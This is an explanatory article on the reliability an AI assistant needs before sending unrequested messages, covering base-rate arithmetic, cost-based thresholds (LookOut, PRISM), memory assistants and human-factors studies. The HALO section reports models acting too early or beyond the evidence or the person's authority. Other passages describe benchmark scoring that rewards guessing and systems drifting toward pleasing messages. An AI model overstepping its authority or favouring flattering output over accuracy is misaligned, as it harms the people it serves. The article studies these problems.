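# How Reliable Must an AI System Be Before It Informs People Unasked?

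## From answering questions to volunteering information

An AI system can answer questions, as a chatbot does, or it can send people information they haven't asked for, as a bank's fraud detector does when it texts a customer about a strange payment. Language models have widened the range of information a system can volunteer, since one program can now read a person's mail, calendar and conversations and comment on any of them. There is no agreed figure for how often a system must be right before it may volunteer information. Some developers have calculated one from the consequences of errors, some institutions have imposed or debated one, and some systems have gone into use without a stated figure.

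### Oracles, informers and controllers

The names for the two roles come from writing about much more powerful machines. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted possible advanced AI systems into "castes". Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 15* (2014), a summary written for an online reading group, gives his definitions. An oracle only answers questions; a pocket calculator is already a superhuman oracle within its narrow field. A genie carries out a command and then waits for the next. A sovereign acts in the world without waiting for commands, in pursuit of goals that may be long-range. The oracle attracted interest as a safety measure. *Oracle AI*, a short reference entry by Pablo on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes it as a proposed solution to the alignment problem, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people actually want. Bostrom thought that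 any of the castes could more or less emulate the others, so that they differ as approaches to control but hardly at all in what they could ultimately do.

Oracles and genies both wait for a request, which an oracle answers with information and a genie with action. Sovereigns act without being asked, but the scheme has no category for systems that only inform people unasked. Ozzie Gooen (2021) proposed two candidates in *Beyond Questions & Answers*, a short sequence of posts on the forum LessWrong. His post "Oracles, Informers, and Controllers", dated 25 May 2021, defines an informer as a system that actively sends selected information to people. In his modest examples, Apple's assistant Siri notices a dinner in the calendar and offers to silence the phone, or suggests sending a birthday message to the user's mother. He adds that recommender systems such as YouTube's are arguably informers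 too. A controller is the extreme form. It has a suggestion ready for nearly every decision in a person's life, from investments to jokes for the next meeting, and the suggestions are so good that departing from any of them would leave the person worse off on average. A controller has no formal power, but it still governs its recipient's life if the recipient trusts it enough.

Gooen argues that turning an oracle, which answers questions, into an informer, which volunteers information, is technically trivial. A small program can send any general-purpose oracle two questions every minute: what is the most important thing the user could know right now, and is it valuable enough to bring to the user's attention now? If the second answer is yes, the program forwards the first answer to the user.

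People now run loops of roughly this kind. The documentation of OpenClaw, a program that runs a personal AI agent, describes a "heartbeat" that wakes the agent every 30 minutes by default, or every hour under some login methods. The standard instruction tells the model to read a checklist, if the user has written one, and to reply with a fixed code if nothing needs attention. The program discards that reply, so the user sees nothing. Any other reply counts as an alert, although by default no alert goes to an outside channel such as WhatsApp until the user names a destination. Users can set how often the loop runs, during which hours, and where its messages go, but not how sure the model must be before it raises an alert. The model has to judge afresh on every run whether anything "needs attention". Gooen was therefore right that the code is easy, and all the difficulty is in the second half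 of his question, whether a thing is valuable *enough*.

He also claims that the role a system gets depends mainly on relative trust, meaning how far a person trusts the system over their own judgement. The more people trust a system, the more autonomy they will grant it, and he expects competitive pressure to push some people to grant it quickly even where that is risky. He says he has no particular line to draw between oracles, informers and controllers.

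The word "relative" matters here because it means judging the system against the recipient rather than against perfection. A reminder service whose messages are right 70% of the time may be very useful to a man who forgets half his appointments but annoy a colleague who forgets none. If that is the test, it cannot produce a single reliability figure, because the comparison differs for each recipient and subject.

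Trust may not follow reliability at all. In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026) studied people who treat language models as authorities on personal questions, such as whether to leave a job. (Bostrom uses "oracle" in a different sense.) They classified 68,000 prompts from public collections and another 140,000 donated by 52 participants, and found that this use grew between 2023 and 2026. The participants underestimated how often they did this, and many were surprised and unhappy when they saw the tally. In a separate experiment with 520 people, those who viewed AI more warmly and positively were more likely to use it this way. Such questions have no agreed right answer, so people's trust could not have been based on measured accuracy. All of these people were asking questions, so the study doesn't show whether trust in unasked messages grows the same way, though it would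 be odd if that trust followed reliability much more closely. Relative trust looks plausible as a description of how systems will gain autonomy, but using it to decide when they should requires somebody to measure their reliability separately.

### What a question supplies

A person who asks a question picks the topic, shows that she wants to know, and chooses a moment when she can listen, so the system doesn't have to work these out. She can usually judge the reply reasonably well too, because she knows why she asked. A *push*, meaning one unrequested message from a system to a person, has none of these advantages.

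A system that volunteers information has to be right about more than one that only answers questions. An answer succeeds if it is true and relevant, but a true statement that nobody requested can still fail because the recipient already knows it or has no use for it at the time. The system has to infer what the recipient needs, with much weaker evidence than a question would provide.

The best reason for wanting informers, however, is that people often do not ask when they should. *Exploring Visual Access and Proactive AI Tutoring for Handwritten Mathematics* is a 2026 study of an AI tutor that could see learners' handwritten work and speak up unasked. Learners seldom asked it to find their errors, as one might expect, since people who have not noticed a mistake do not know to ask about it. The added error-spotting came from the tutor's unasked messages. It stayed silent after 96% of its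 analyses, sending about four messages per learner and none to eight of the 40 participants. Those who received messages rated them as more supportive than interrupting, and 11 of the 12 participants who wanted more had already received some.

It is hard to say why learners welcomed the tutor's messages. There were few of them, which alone may explain it, as acknowledged in the study. The tutor also sent messages in response to evidence of an error, while some earlier assistants did so when the user paused, and this difference may have mattered as much as the number of messages. Learners can also like a hint that is wrong, so their approval doesn't show that the tutor was accurate.

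Every push also takes the user's attention, even when it turns out to be right. Researchers in human-computer interaction have treated this as a trade-off for decades. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) traces the idea to Eric Horvitz, who framed an assistant's initiative as a decision under uncertainty about whether to act now, given the interruption, ask the user first, or wait. The survey also describes Iqbal and Bailey's finding that holding notifications until a natural break in a task can reduce frustration and speed up reactions. How long to hold them depends partly on how relevant they are to the task.

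So the disruption caused by an interruption varies. It generally increases with how busy the recipient is, according to *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (2026), which also suggests that interrupting a user who is already waiting for a program to finish may be less disruptive. *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026) reviews evidence that receptivity depends on a message's content and source, how the person has dealt with earlier messages, and what they are doing at the time. People also differ in how much initiative they want from a machine. Whether a message is worth sending therefore depends on the recipient and the timing as well as on its accuracy.

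Designers tend to describe this trade-off without putting numbers on it. For example, *Time and Space* (2026), a design for a personal agent's memory, covers reminders about unfinished business with a deadline, such as an unpaid ticket. The agent sends a reminder only if the deadline falls within a set window, the matter is still open, and the expected value of acting outweighs the disruption. Relevance alone is not a sufficient trigger in this design, because it would turn reminders into a stream of notifications. That seems right, but the design leaves both the value and the disruption for whoever builds a concrete policy to quantify.

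Errors can also be harder to catch in information that nobody requested. A person who asks when the pharmacy closes will notice if the reply concerns a different pharmacy. An unrequested message may reach someone who is busy with other work, lacks the background to judge it, and has no particular reason to check it. That person may then believe or act on an error.

### Precision, recall and the base rate

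Several proportions are called accuracy, and the ones that make an informer look best are often the least informative. Suppose a system examines 10,000 cases, and 100 of them contain something worth reporting. The *base rate* is then 1%. *Recall*, called sensitivity in medicine, is the share of those 100 cases that the system reports. *Specificity* is the share of the other 9,900 cases in which the system reports nothing. *Precision*, called positive predictive value in medicine, is the share of the system's pushes that are right. A *false alarm* is a push that reports something untrue or not worth the recipient's attention.

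Now give the system 95% recall and 95% specificity. It reports 95 of the 100 events. It also speaks up in 5% of the 9,900 uneventful cases, which makes 495 false alarms. Of its 590 pushes only 95 are right, a precision of about 16%. The general formula is:

precision = (recall × base rate) ÷ [recall × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

With recall and specificity fixed at 95%, precision depends entirely on how common the event is.

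| Base rate | Pushes per 10,000 cases | Right pushes | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,000 | 4,750 | 95% |
| 10% | 1,400 | 950 | 68% |
| 1% | 590 | 95 | 16% |
| 0.1% | about 509 | about 10 | 2% |

Better recall hardly helps. Catching all 100 events in the example would raise the system's precision only from 16% to 17%. Precision is low because uneventful cases are so numerous that they produce most of the alerts. To reach 95% precision at a 1% base rate while still catching 95 events, the system could raise only five false alarms in 9,900 uneventful cases, a specificity of about 99.95%. It would have to cut its false alarms by a factor of 99.

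This arithmetic is also the clearest reason why a good oracle can make a bad informer. A question is evidence. Someone who asks whether a mole looks dangerous has usually noticed something about the mole, and the base rate among moles that people ask about is higher than among all moles. If half of the cases people ask about contain the event, the system in the example is right in 95% of its positive reports. Point the same system, unchanged, at everybody's moles, where perhaps one in a hundred is dangerous, and 84% of its positive reports are false alarms. (Real cases are less tidy. The ones people ask about may be harder to judge, so recall and specificity would probably shift as well.)

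More frequent checks produce more false alarms. Gooen's loop runs its check once a minute, or 1,440 times a day. With 95% specificity, and hardly any of those minutes containing real news, it would send about 72 false alarms a day, compared with between two and three if it checked every half hour. A real system's errors would cluster, since whatever misled it at 9:00 is still there at 9:01, and a sensible program would suppress the repeat. Still, limiting the minute-by-minute loop to one false alarm a day requires a specificity of about 99.93%.

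A developer can raise precision by requiring the system to be more confident before it speaks, but recall drops because the system then misses some real events. The right confidence threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does. A precision of 16% would be intolerable for birthday reminders but might be quite acceptable for gas leak warnings, because checking takes a minute and a missed leak can kill. *PRISM* (2026) is one of the systems that derive the threshold from these harms. An unprompted message is expected to do more good than harm when its probability of being right is above the *break-even threshold*, written p*.

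A bar of this kind depends on the system's *calibration*, which is how closely its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Of the claims a calibrated system makes with 80% confidence, 80% are true. An overconfident system that states 90% confidence but is right 60% of the time will clear an 80% bar and send messages it should have withheld. A calibrated system can also be useless. If a system assigned a probability of 1% to every case in the example, it would be perfectly calibrated but would never tell anyone anything.

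Calibration also doesn't carry over from answering questions to volunteering information. Suppose developers calibrate a system on questions where half the cases contain the event, and it learns, correctly for that setting, that its positive findings are right 95% of the time. If it then volunteers findings from a stream of cases where only 1% contain the event, it will still report 95% confidence in positive findings that are right 16% of the time. Good calibration on a question-and-answer benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a system will be well calibrated when it informs people unasked.

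Recall is hard to measure for a more practical reason. Recipients can complain about a false alarm, but nobody will notice a missing notification unless they look for the event by other means. *Time and Space* plans to measure false alarms fairly directly, by counting the interruptions that users reject, but its only measure of wrongful silence is how often the system abstains overall.

### A memory assistant with two standards

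Jawaid, Uddin and colleagues (2026), in *REMORA*, describe a system that both answers questions and volunteers information, and holds volunteering to a higher standard. REMORA is a voice assistant for people with failing memories, built at Salim Habib University in Karachi. It records conversations with consent and stores the appointments, tasks, names and instructions it finds in them for later recall. In Query Mode, it answers the user's questions. In Assisted Recall, it listens to what is happening, infers that a memory might help, and offers a cue unasked.

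Unasked cues are held to a stricter standard than answers because a useless cue does more harm. A user who gets a useless answer can discard it and ask again, but a useless cue interrupts a conversation that was going well, and Jawaid and colleagues observe that users switch off assistants that interrupt repeatedly. An unasked cue must therefore pass three checks. The recent conversation must yield a well-formed query, the search must return usable evidence, and the cue must neither repeat what somebody has just said nor speak aloud a memory attributable to a third party, since people other than the user may be listening. If any check fails, the system stays silent, and its designers want it to err on the side of silence.

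They intend the evidence gate to be stricter for a cue than for an answer, but they do not say how much stricter. They state that quantifying the difference requires retrieval measurements they have not yet reported. They also have not yet reported their measurements of whether answers match the stored evidence and whether the system declines when it should.

The technical details suggest that the difference between the two modes is for now mostly an intention. The published algorithm applies the same minimum evidence score to both. According to an appendix on reproducibility, the running system has no minimum, and Jawaid and colleagues name adding one as their first priority. This would not be simple, because the system scores a record by its rank in several searches. A record that comes first in one search gets 1/61 from it, whether it fits the moment perfectly or is only the closest match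 in the store. As they point out, ranking functions return their best candidates even when nothing relevant exists. An empty result, which closes the second gate, should therefore be fairly rare once the store has filled up. The system thus relies heavily on its instruction to the language model, which is to form a query if the need is clear and "confidence is high", with no numerical threshold for "high".

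REMORA's users are also especially badly placed to check information it volunteers, since the system exists to replace their own recollection. Each answer comes with a pointer to the conversation behind it, which helps unless the transcript is wrong. In tests on recorded English speech, 6% to 12% of words were transcribed incorrectly, depending on the conditions. Nearly all the errors substituted one word for another, so a faulty transcript still reads fluently.

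The measurements that Jawaid and colleagues have planned would fill only part of the gap. Their test set has 250 questions about 25 conversations, and 70 of the questions concern things nobody said, to test whether the system declines to answer. The other 72% have an answer in the store. For an assistant that listens all day, a far smaller share of moments will call for a cue, so by the arithmetic above its precision will be lower than the test set implies. The pilot study does not settle the matter either, because its ten participants all asked for what they wanted to know. A *silent trial* would address it directly. Assisted Recall would run through ordinary days and record each cue it would have spoken, without speaking it, and the users or their carers would mark the ones they would have wanted.

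## LookOut and PRISM: a threshold calculated from costs

REMORA's designers want unasked cues to meet a stricter standard than answers, but they have no numerical threshold for it. Researchers have known since the 1990s how to calculate one. Horvitz (1999), in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, described LookOut, a Microsoft Research program that read email alongside its user and decided when to offer scheduling help. PRISM and several other recent assistants use rules derived from LookOut's. The algebra takes only a few lines, and most of the difficulty is in estimating the inputs accurately.

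### Four outcomes and a threshold

LookOut ran on top of Microsoft Outlook. When the user opened a message, a text classifier estimated the probability that she would want to look at her calendar or make an appointment because of it. If the probability was high enough, LookOut searched the message for a date and time, opened her calendar, and filled in an appointment for her to correct or save. Otherwise it did nothing unless she clicked an icon to start it.

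Horvitz calculated the threshold from four possible outcomes. The user either wants the help or doesn't, and the program either acts or doesn't. Each outcome has a utility, a number from 0 to 1 for how good it is for the user. He doesn't specify the values, so the ones below are invented.

| | She wants help | She doesn't want help |
|---|---|---|
| LookOut acts | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| LookOut does nothing | 0.4 | 1.0 |

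Let p be the probability that she wants help. The expected utility of each option is the average of its two outcomes, weighted by how likely they are:

acting = p × 1.0 + (1 − p) × 0.6

doing nothing = p × 0.4 + (1 − p) × 1.0

Doing nothing is better when p is close to 0, and acting is better when p is close to 1. The two are equal at p = 0.40, which is the break-even threshold p*. For any four utilities, setting the two lines equal gives:

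p* = loss from unwanted help ÷ (loss from unwanted help + gain from wanted help)

The loss is the difference within the right-hand column (here 0.4), and the gain is the difference within the left-hand column (0.6).

Horvitz stresses that this threshold changes with circumstances. If the user is deep in another task, an unwanted calendar window is worse for her, and lowering its utility from 0.6 to 0.1 raises p* to 0.60. If she is in a hurry, going without help she wants is worse, and lowering that utility from 0.4 to 0.1 instead reduces p* to about 0.31. A single reliability figure for LookOut would therefore be wrong for the same person at some times of day.

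LookOut could also ask the user whether she wants help. An unwanted question is usually less annoying than an unwanted calendar window, but if she does want help, asking first delays it. Suppose asking is worth 0.85 whether or not she wants help. Then silence is best when p is below 0.25, asking is best between 0.25 and 0.625, and acting is best above 0.625. These two thresholds replace the single threshold of 0.40. If she is concentrating so hard that a question is worth only 0.7, asking is never best, and the threshold is again 0.40.

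Asking first is less useful for a system that only informs people than it was for LookOut. "Would you like to know something about your three o'clock meeting?" takes about as much attention as "Your three o'clock meeting has moved." Asking helps when the full message is long, embarrassing or disruptive, but otherwise it just adds another interruption.

Other parts of LookOut's design may carry over better. When it could not find an exact day and time, it showed the relevant week, a less specific answer that was more likely to be right. It could also run in a manual mode that only put a red check mark on its icon when it would have acted, so an unwanted offer barely interrupted the user. It waited before offering help, and waited longer after long messages, because Horvitz's team had timed how long people read before they turned to their calendars.

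### The rule for a push

For unrequested messages it is easier to count from silence, which gets a value of zero. A right message brings the recipient a benefit B. A wrong one does harm C. Every message, right or wrong, costs some attention, A. A message with probability p of being right is then worth, on average:

p × B − (1 − p) × C − A

This is above zero when p is greater than:

p* = (C + A) / (B + C)

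This formula is Horvitz's rule with a gain of B − A from a right message and a loss of C + A from a wrong one. It has no separate term for a missed message because B is already how much better off the recipient is for being told than for not being told. B is therefore small for someone who would have found out anyway.

Suppose that news of a moved meeting benefits the recipient by 10, a false report harms him by 5, and the effort of reading any message subtracts 1. The threshold is 6/15, or 0.40. If the message is instead a tip about a slightly faster route home, the benefit might be only 2, with the same harm and effort. The threshold is then 6/7, or about 0.86. The second system must be right more than twice as often as the first because its correct messages are worth less.

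| Benefit B | Harm C | Attention A | p* for a push | p* for an answer (A = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 5 | 1 | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 5 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 10 | 1 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 1 | 0.334 | 0.333 |

In the third row, the message is worth no more than the attention it takes, so even a system that is never wrong should not send it.

The last column applies to questions. Someone who asks is already giving the subject their attention, so A is close to zero and the threshold is lower. The difference between the two columns is A / (B + C), which is noticeable for trivial messages and negligible for important ones. Attention alone therefore can't justify a much higher threshold for a serious warning than for an answer on the same subject, and any larger difference has to come from B and C. The person who asked probably wants the information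 more, which raises B, and the person who didn't ask is less likely to catch an error, which raises C. In the fourth row, doubling the harm of an error raises the threshold by more than A does.

The threshold applies to each message, while precision is an average over all of them. If B, C and A are the same for every message, a system with a precision below p* does more harm than good overall. A system with a precision above p* can still send some messages whose expected harm exceeds their expected benefit. With a threshold of 0.40, for example, a system might send 80 messages that are 90% likely to be right and 20 that are 10% likely. Its precision would be about 74%, but it should not have sent the 20 messages that fell below the threshold.

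Kalai and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, apply the same arithmetic in the opposite direction. They start from a confidence level t and choose the penalty that makes it the break-even point. Their proposed test instructions tell a model to answer only if it is more than t confident. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. Put B = 1, C = t/(1 − t) and A = 0 into the formula above and p* comes out as exactly t. A threshold of 0.5 goes with a penalty of 1, and a threshold of 0.9 with a penalty of 9. (The paper prints a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75. The formula gives 3.)

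They want such tests because nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined mark answers right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". Guessing therefore always scores at least as well as abstaining, which amounts to a threshold of zero. This matters for informers because developers who select models for high scores on these benchmarks are selecting for models that always answer. A benchmark with explicit penalties would reward models for estimating their own confidence accurately, though it would not test whether anyone needed the information. A later section covers OpenAI's use of a comparable cost formula for automated comments on code.

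### PRISM's moving threshold

*PRISM* is an attempt to build this kind of rule into a language-model assistant. The assistant follows a stream of events, such as edits to a program or a document, and decides at each step whether to offer help. It first estimates two probabilities, that the user needs help and that she would accept an offer. It then compares the second with a threshold that depends on the first:

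threshold = cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + probability of need × cost of a miss)

This is the break-even formula without A and with the benefit scaled down when the need for help is uncertain. Suppose a miss is twice as bad as a false alarm. If help is certainly needed, PRISM speaks when acceptance is at least 33% likely. The threshold rises to 50% if need is 50% likely, and to 83% if need is 10% likely.

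The derivation assigns no penalty to an accepted offer, even if it distracted the user from something else. It also multiplies the two probabilities to get the chance that help is both needed and welcome. This is correct only if need and acceptance are unrelated once the system has taken the context into account. People presumably accept help more readily when they need it. If so, the product underestimates the chance that help is both needed and welcome, and the threshold is somewhat too high.

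When the estimated acceptance falls within 0.1 of the threshold, PRISM runs a second, slower round of reasoning. About 11% of cases went through this check. In the developers' comparison, precision was 71% with fast decisions only, 75% with slow reasoning on every case, and 79% with slow reasoning on only the borderline cases. The selective check added only about 20 milliseconds to the 95th-percentile response time. Oddly, slow reasoning worked better on the borderline cases alone than on every case, but the test set was so small that a four-point difference amounts to about ten examples. Another table gives 73% for what appears to be the same setting. Spending more effort near the threshold is sensible, but these figures are weak evidence of how much it helps.

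PRISM's developers trained Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, on 1,800 examples labelled by a larger model, DeepSeek-R1. They tested it on 233 clips from ProactiveBench, a public collection of event streams from coding, writing and daily life. Three language models decided by majority vote whether each offer was needed and likely to be accepted. One of the three was DeepSeek-R1, which had also labelled the training examples. As a check, seven volunteers labelled 229 events, and the models' majority vote agreed with the volunteers' 89% of the time.

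| System | Judge | Precision | Recall | "False-alarm rate" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | models | 45% | 98% | 55% |
| GPT-4o | models | 48% | 98% | 52% |
| Qwen2-7B-Proactive | models | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | models | 72% | 98% | 28% |
| Qwen3-8B, before PRISM training | models | 73% | 74% | 27% |
| PRISM | models | 77% | 99% | 23% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | people | 70% | 99% | 30% |
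| PRISM | people | 74% | 99% | 26% |

The developers' "false-alarm rate" is the share of offers that were wrong, or 100% minus precision. It doesn't measure how often the assistant spoke during uneventful moments, which would matter most over a whole day.

A rough reconstruction from PRISM's published precision, recall and overall accuracy on 233 clips gives 178 right offers, 53 wrong offers, two missed opportunities and no correct silences. If each clip counts once, PRISM spoke in 231 clips and was wrong to stay silent in the other two. On those figures, its advantage over GPT-4o came from making better offers, and the threshold prevented almost no offers. Tables for other cost settings imply some correct silences, so the threshold can work, but the headline result doesn't demonstrate this.

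An appendix to PRISM also gives a different formula for the threshold, which it describes as the default in the code and the source of all the reported results. This formula raises the threshold as help becomes more likely to be needed, when it should lower it. If a miss counts twice as much as a false alarm, the formula requires a 67% chance that the user will accept help when it is certainly needed, but only a 17% chance when need is 10% likely. The appendix concerns a summary score, and the mistake may be confined to that score or to the write-up. Until this is settled, PRISM is better evidence that developers can write down a cost-based rule than that the rule improves an assistant.

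### What people reject

The general-purpose models that PRISM beat were old by the time it appeared. *HALO* (Pei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, several of them much newer. Each model read a fictional person's emails, calendar, chats and files up to some moment, then either acted or left the person alone. Twenty human annotators judged 8,000 of these responses. They accepted 73% of the responses from the best model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, and 30% from the weakest, GPT-OSS-20B.

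That score counts justified silence as a success. When the models did intervene, the annotators accepted about 72% of Gemini 3.8 Flash's interventions and 55% of those from Qwen3.8-27B, which almost never stayed silent. Most interventions only drew attention to something, though some prepared or carried out an action. A precision of 0.72 would exceed the threshold of 0.40 for the moved meeting but not the threshold of 0.86 for the faster route home. Every scenario was designed to contain a need, so precision would probably be lower on an ordinary day.

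The models' main fault was taking too much initiative. Of the responses that the annotators rejected, 61% came too early or went further than the evidence or the person's authority allowed. The two best models took no action in about 30% of cases, compared with less than 5% for most of the others. They were also wrongly silent more often, in roughly 7% of all their responses, but still performed best overall. *PASK* (Xie, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar division in its tests, where many models were good at helping or at staying silent but not at both.

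Annotators don't experience interruptions as users do. In *Oops, Not Now*, Li, Maram and colleagues (2026) gave an assistant called PEARL to ten people with computer science degrees playing a puzzle game about parallel programming. By default, PEARL commented whenever a player connected two parts of the puzzle, with no pause between comments. Four of the ten complained about the interruptions, and at least five minimised the assistant or stopped using it. One said it "was telling me the answer before I asked it." Another said it gave feedback on changes he had not finished.

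The players rarely objected to what PEARL told them, and several liked the same explanations when they had asked for them. In the formula, their complaint concerned A, and also B, which was smaller because they wanted to solve the puzzle themselves. Making PEARL more accurate would have helped them little. The mathematics tutor in the previous section also offered unrequested help with unfinished work, but only rarely, which may be why its learners mostly welcomed it.

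People can also like frequent guidance if they need it. *Pro²Assist* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant for augmented-reality glasses that follows the wearer through tasks such as making tea and offers help at each step. The assistant compares each new judgement with its earlier ones so that one mistaken judgement is less likely to trigger a message. In a study with 20 users, 90% found it useful, and agreement was particularly strong among those who did not know the task. B would be close to zero for someone who has made tea many times.

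### Who sets the costs

Multiplying B, C and A by the same number leaves p* unchanged, so a developer doesn't need to put an absolute value on a message. The developer could instead ask people how many wrong messages they would accept for each right one, which they can probably answer more sensibly than they can assign a utility to a calendar window. A threshold of 0.40 corresponds to three wrong messages for every two right ones, and a threshold of 0.86 to one wrong message for every six right ones.

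LookOut came with default utilities, but users could change these or set its two thresholds directly. Horvitz notes that a user who sets the thresholds is still assuming utilities without stating them. For example, a user who demands 90% confidence is treating an unwanted interruption as nine times as bad as missing help they wanted.

Recent developers have mostly left the costs unspecified or chosen values themselves. *PRISM* tries ratios of false-alarm cost to miss cost from 1:4 to 1.2:1. As the ratio increased, precision rose from 70% to 77% and recall fell from 100% to 90%. None of the ratios were based on measurements of how an interruption or a miss affected anyone. Xie and colleagues use an adjustable factor to weigh interruption against help. *Time and Space* suggests estimating a reminder's value from the consequences of missing the deadline, and its cost from how the user has recently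 responded. This is a reasonable start, but a user who ignores reminders may be busy or may be the person who most needs them.

Kalai and colleagues doubt that it is practical to match penalties to real harms, because the harms depend on the problem, the application and the users. For a benchmark, they accept somewhat arbitrary thresholds as long as the instructions state them. Such thresholds work for ranking models, but not for deciding whether to message a particular person, because they would make the amount of harm arbitrary too.

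Personal settings would help, but a new assistant doesn't yet know its user, and early mistakes may be the ones that lead people to turn it off. *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* describes training an assistant on simulated people first, then adjusting it to each real user's feedback. This improves its first guess about timing and initiative. It can't show how much harm a false message would do, because the simulated people don't suffer any consequences.

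The formula also uses only the average harm, so it treats a C of 5 every time the same as a C of 5,000 once in 1,000 cases and zero in the rest. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) proposes a separate limit on the probability of severe loss, which no amount of expected benefit may override, along with budgets for the total interruption and loss of privacy a system may cause. These limits seem necessary wherever a message could lead someone to take the wrong medicine or accuse the wrong person. But someone has to choose them, so people must again make a judgment that the formula was supposed to replace.

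### Whether the probabilities mean anything

A calculated threshold works only if the system's probabilities are calibrated for the cases it handles, and LookOut's may not have been. Its classifier learned from about 500 messages that concerned scheduling and 500 that did not. If the classifier assumed that even mix but only one in ten of a user's messages concerned scheduling, a message it scored at 80% would have about a 31% chance of concerning scheduling. The program could correct this over time by learning from the user's own mail, but Horvitz reports no figures for how often its offers were right.

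*PRISM* reports a direct test of the problem, in which three rules were applied to the same underlying model before any special training. A threshold of 0.5 gave 72% precision and 92% recall. A threshold calculated from the costs gave 60% and 39%, and one that also varied with estimated need gave 68% and 72%. With unreliable probabilities, then, both calculated thresholds did worse than an arbitrary 0.5. The cost-based threshold reduced precision as well as recall. A stricter threshold should raise precision, unless the offers the model is most sure of are no more likely to be right.

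Training PRISM and then rescaling its probabilities reduced the average gap between stated probability and observed frequency from 22 to 12 percentage points for need and from 13 to 7 for acceptance. Precision rose from 75% to 77%. The remaining errors can still change decisions near the threshold. If a miss costs twice as much as a false alarm and the estimated need is 50%, an error of up to 12 points in either direction puts the threshold anywhere from 0.45 to 0.57. That range may be tolerable for a writing assistant, whose users can quickly dismiss a bad suggestion.

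Larger models don't remove the problem by themselves. Kalai and colleagues report that language models are often well calibrated after their first stage of training, on large amounts of text, but can lose that calibration in the later stages that turn them into assistants. Their example, GPT-4, is an old model, but the concern remains because developers still put every assistant through those later stages.

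### Whether acceptance measures benefit

PRISM's threshold treats acceptance as the sign that a message was worth sending, which its own results show is risky. When acceptance was used alone, without considering whether the user needed help, precision fell to 46%. PRISM explains that users often accept suggestions that are helpful but badly timed. The "users" in this test were again language models acting as judges. Adding an estimate of need recovered most of the lost precision, but the judges also inferred need from the record, and nobody checked whether the help had improved the user's work.

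Acceptance is an unreliable sign that a message was correct. A recipient may accept a false statement because she cannot check it, and this will happen more often the more convincing the system is. She may also dismiss a true warning because it is unwelcome. A system that learns from these reactions will drift towards messages that people like to receive. *Proactive Service Agents* therefore treats trust, engagement and acceptance as evidence to interpret rather than rewards to maximise, and counts long-term benefits only if the user endorses them. This is the right principle, but it leaves developers without their easiest measure of success.

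LookOut instead recorded whether the user opened her calendar within a set time after reading a message, and treated this as a sign that she would have wanted help. It could do this even when it had not offered help, so it had some evidence about the offers it failed to make. But the method misses needs that people don't notice themselves, which are the cases where an unrequested message would help most. If the user overlooks a deadline in a message, for example, she doesn't open her calendar, and LookOut labels the message irrelevant.

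## Laboratory experiments with unreliable alarms

The cost formula gives a threshold only after someone estimates how much a message is worth and how much harm an error does. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have measured the effect of errors more directly by comparing people's performance with and without an unreliable warning system. The best-known threshold from this work is about 70% reliability. Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon concluded in a 2007 review that people tend to do worse with a diagnostic aid below this level than with no aid. Psychologists still cite the figure, and *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) gives it as a range of 70–75%.

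### How Wickens and Dixon got 70%

*Separation Management* (Rein, Masalonis and colleagues, 2012), a technical note for the US Federal Aviation Administration, describes Wickens and Dixon's calculation. They pooled 16 studies that had tested people with an imperfect aid and without one, which gave them 35 comparisons. They scored a comparison +1 if the aid made performance significantly better, −1 if significantly worse, and 0 if there was no significant difference. (A few comparisons scored +2 or −2.) They then fitted a straight line to the scores. It crossed zero at a reliability of 0.70, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.63 to 0.77.

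Reliability here means the share of all cases the aid gets right, including those in which it correctly stays silent:

reliability = (right alerts + correct silences) ÷ all cases

Reliability, the share of all cases a system classifies correctly, is very different from precision when events are rare. The system in the first section, with 95% recall and 95% specificity, is 95% reliable at a base rate of 1%, although only 16% of its alerts are right. A system that never raised an alert would be 99% reliable at that base rate. Laboratory tasks partly obscure this difference because experimenters make events common. In the two experiments described below, roughly half of the cases contained an event.

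Rein and colleagues ran into this difficulty with Conflict Probe, a program that predicts up to 20 minutes ahead that two aircraft will fly too close together. The agency was considering showing its warnings on the main radar display, but controllers generally thought it raised too many false alerts. Engineers had tested it on pairs of aircraft that came within 25 nautical miles and 4,000 feet of each other. When Rein and colleagues counted all the pairs for which the program correctly gave no warning, its reliability was comfortably above the crossover. When they counted none of them, it was well below. Many of the pairs were too far apart to concern a controller, so whether the program passed depended on which uneventful cases were counted.

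### How firm the figure is

Rein and colleagues also repeated the pooling with a better method. They measured how much each aid helped or hurt, whereas Wickens and Dixon had scored only whether the difference was statistically significant. They dropped seven of the 16 studies, mostly because those studies lacked a proper comparison with unaided performance, and added three others. The new line crossed zero benefit at a reliability of 0.65, close to the original figure, but the 95% interval ran from 0.39 to 0.72. Reliability accounted for about a quarter of the variation in results. Neither precision nor recall reliably predicted whether an aid would help.

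Some of their 34 comparisons show how much the results differed. A positive effect means the aid helped, and an effect of 0.8 or −0.8 counts as large.

| Task | Reliability | Precision | Effect on two measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated flight | 60% | 56% | −2.23, −2.37 |
| Operating a drone | 64% | 67% | −0.78, −0.42 |
| Visual search | 67% | unknown | +3.23, +2.89 |
| Visual search | 75% | 23% | +1.84, +1.02 |
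| Operating a drone | 80% | 89% | −0.33, −0.02 |
| Detecting a signal | 95% | 40% | +0.50, +0.43 |

An aid that was right in only one of every four alerts helped people search a display, while one that was right in eight of every nine did not measurably help drone operators. The searchers had only one task, and even unreliable alerts may have given them a place to look first.

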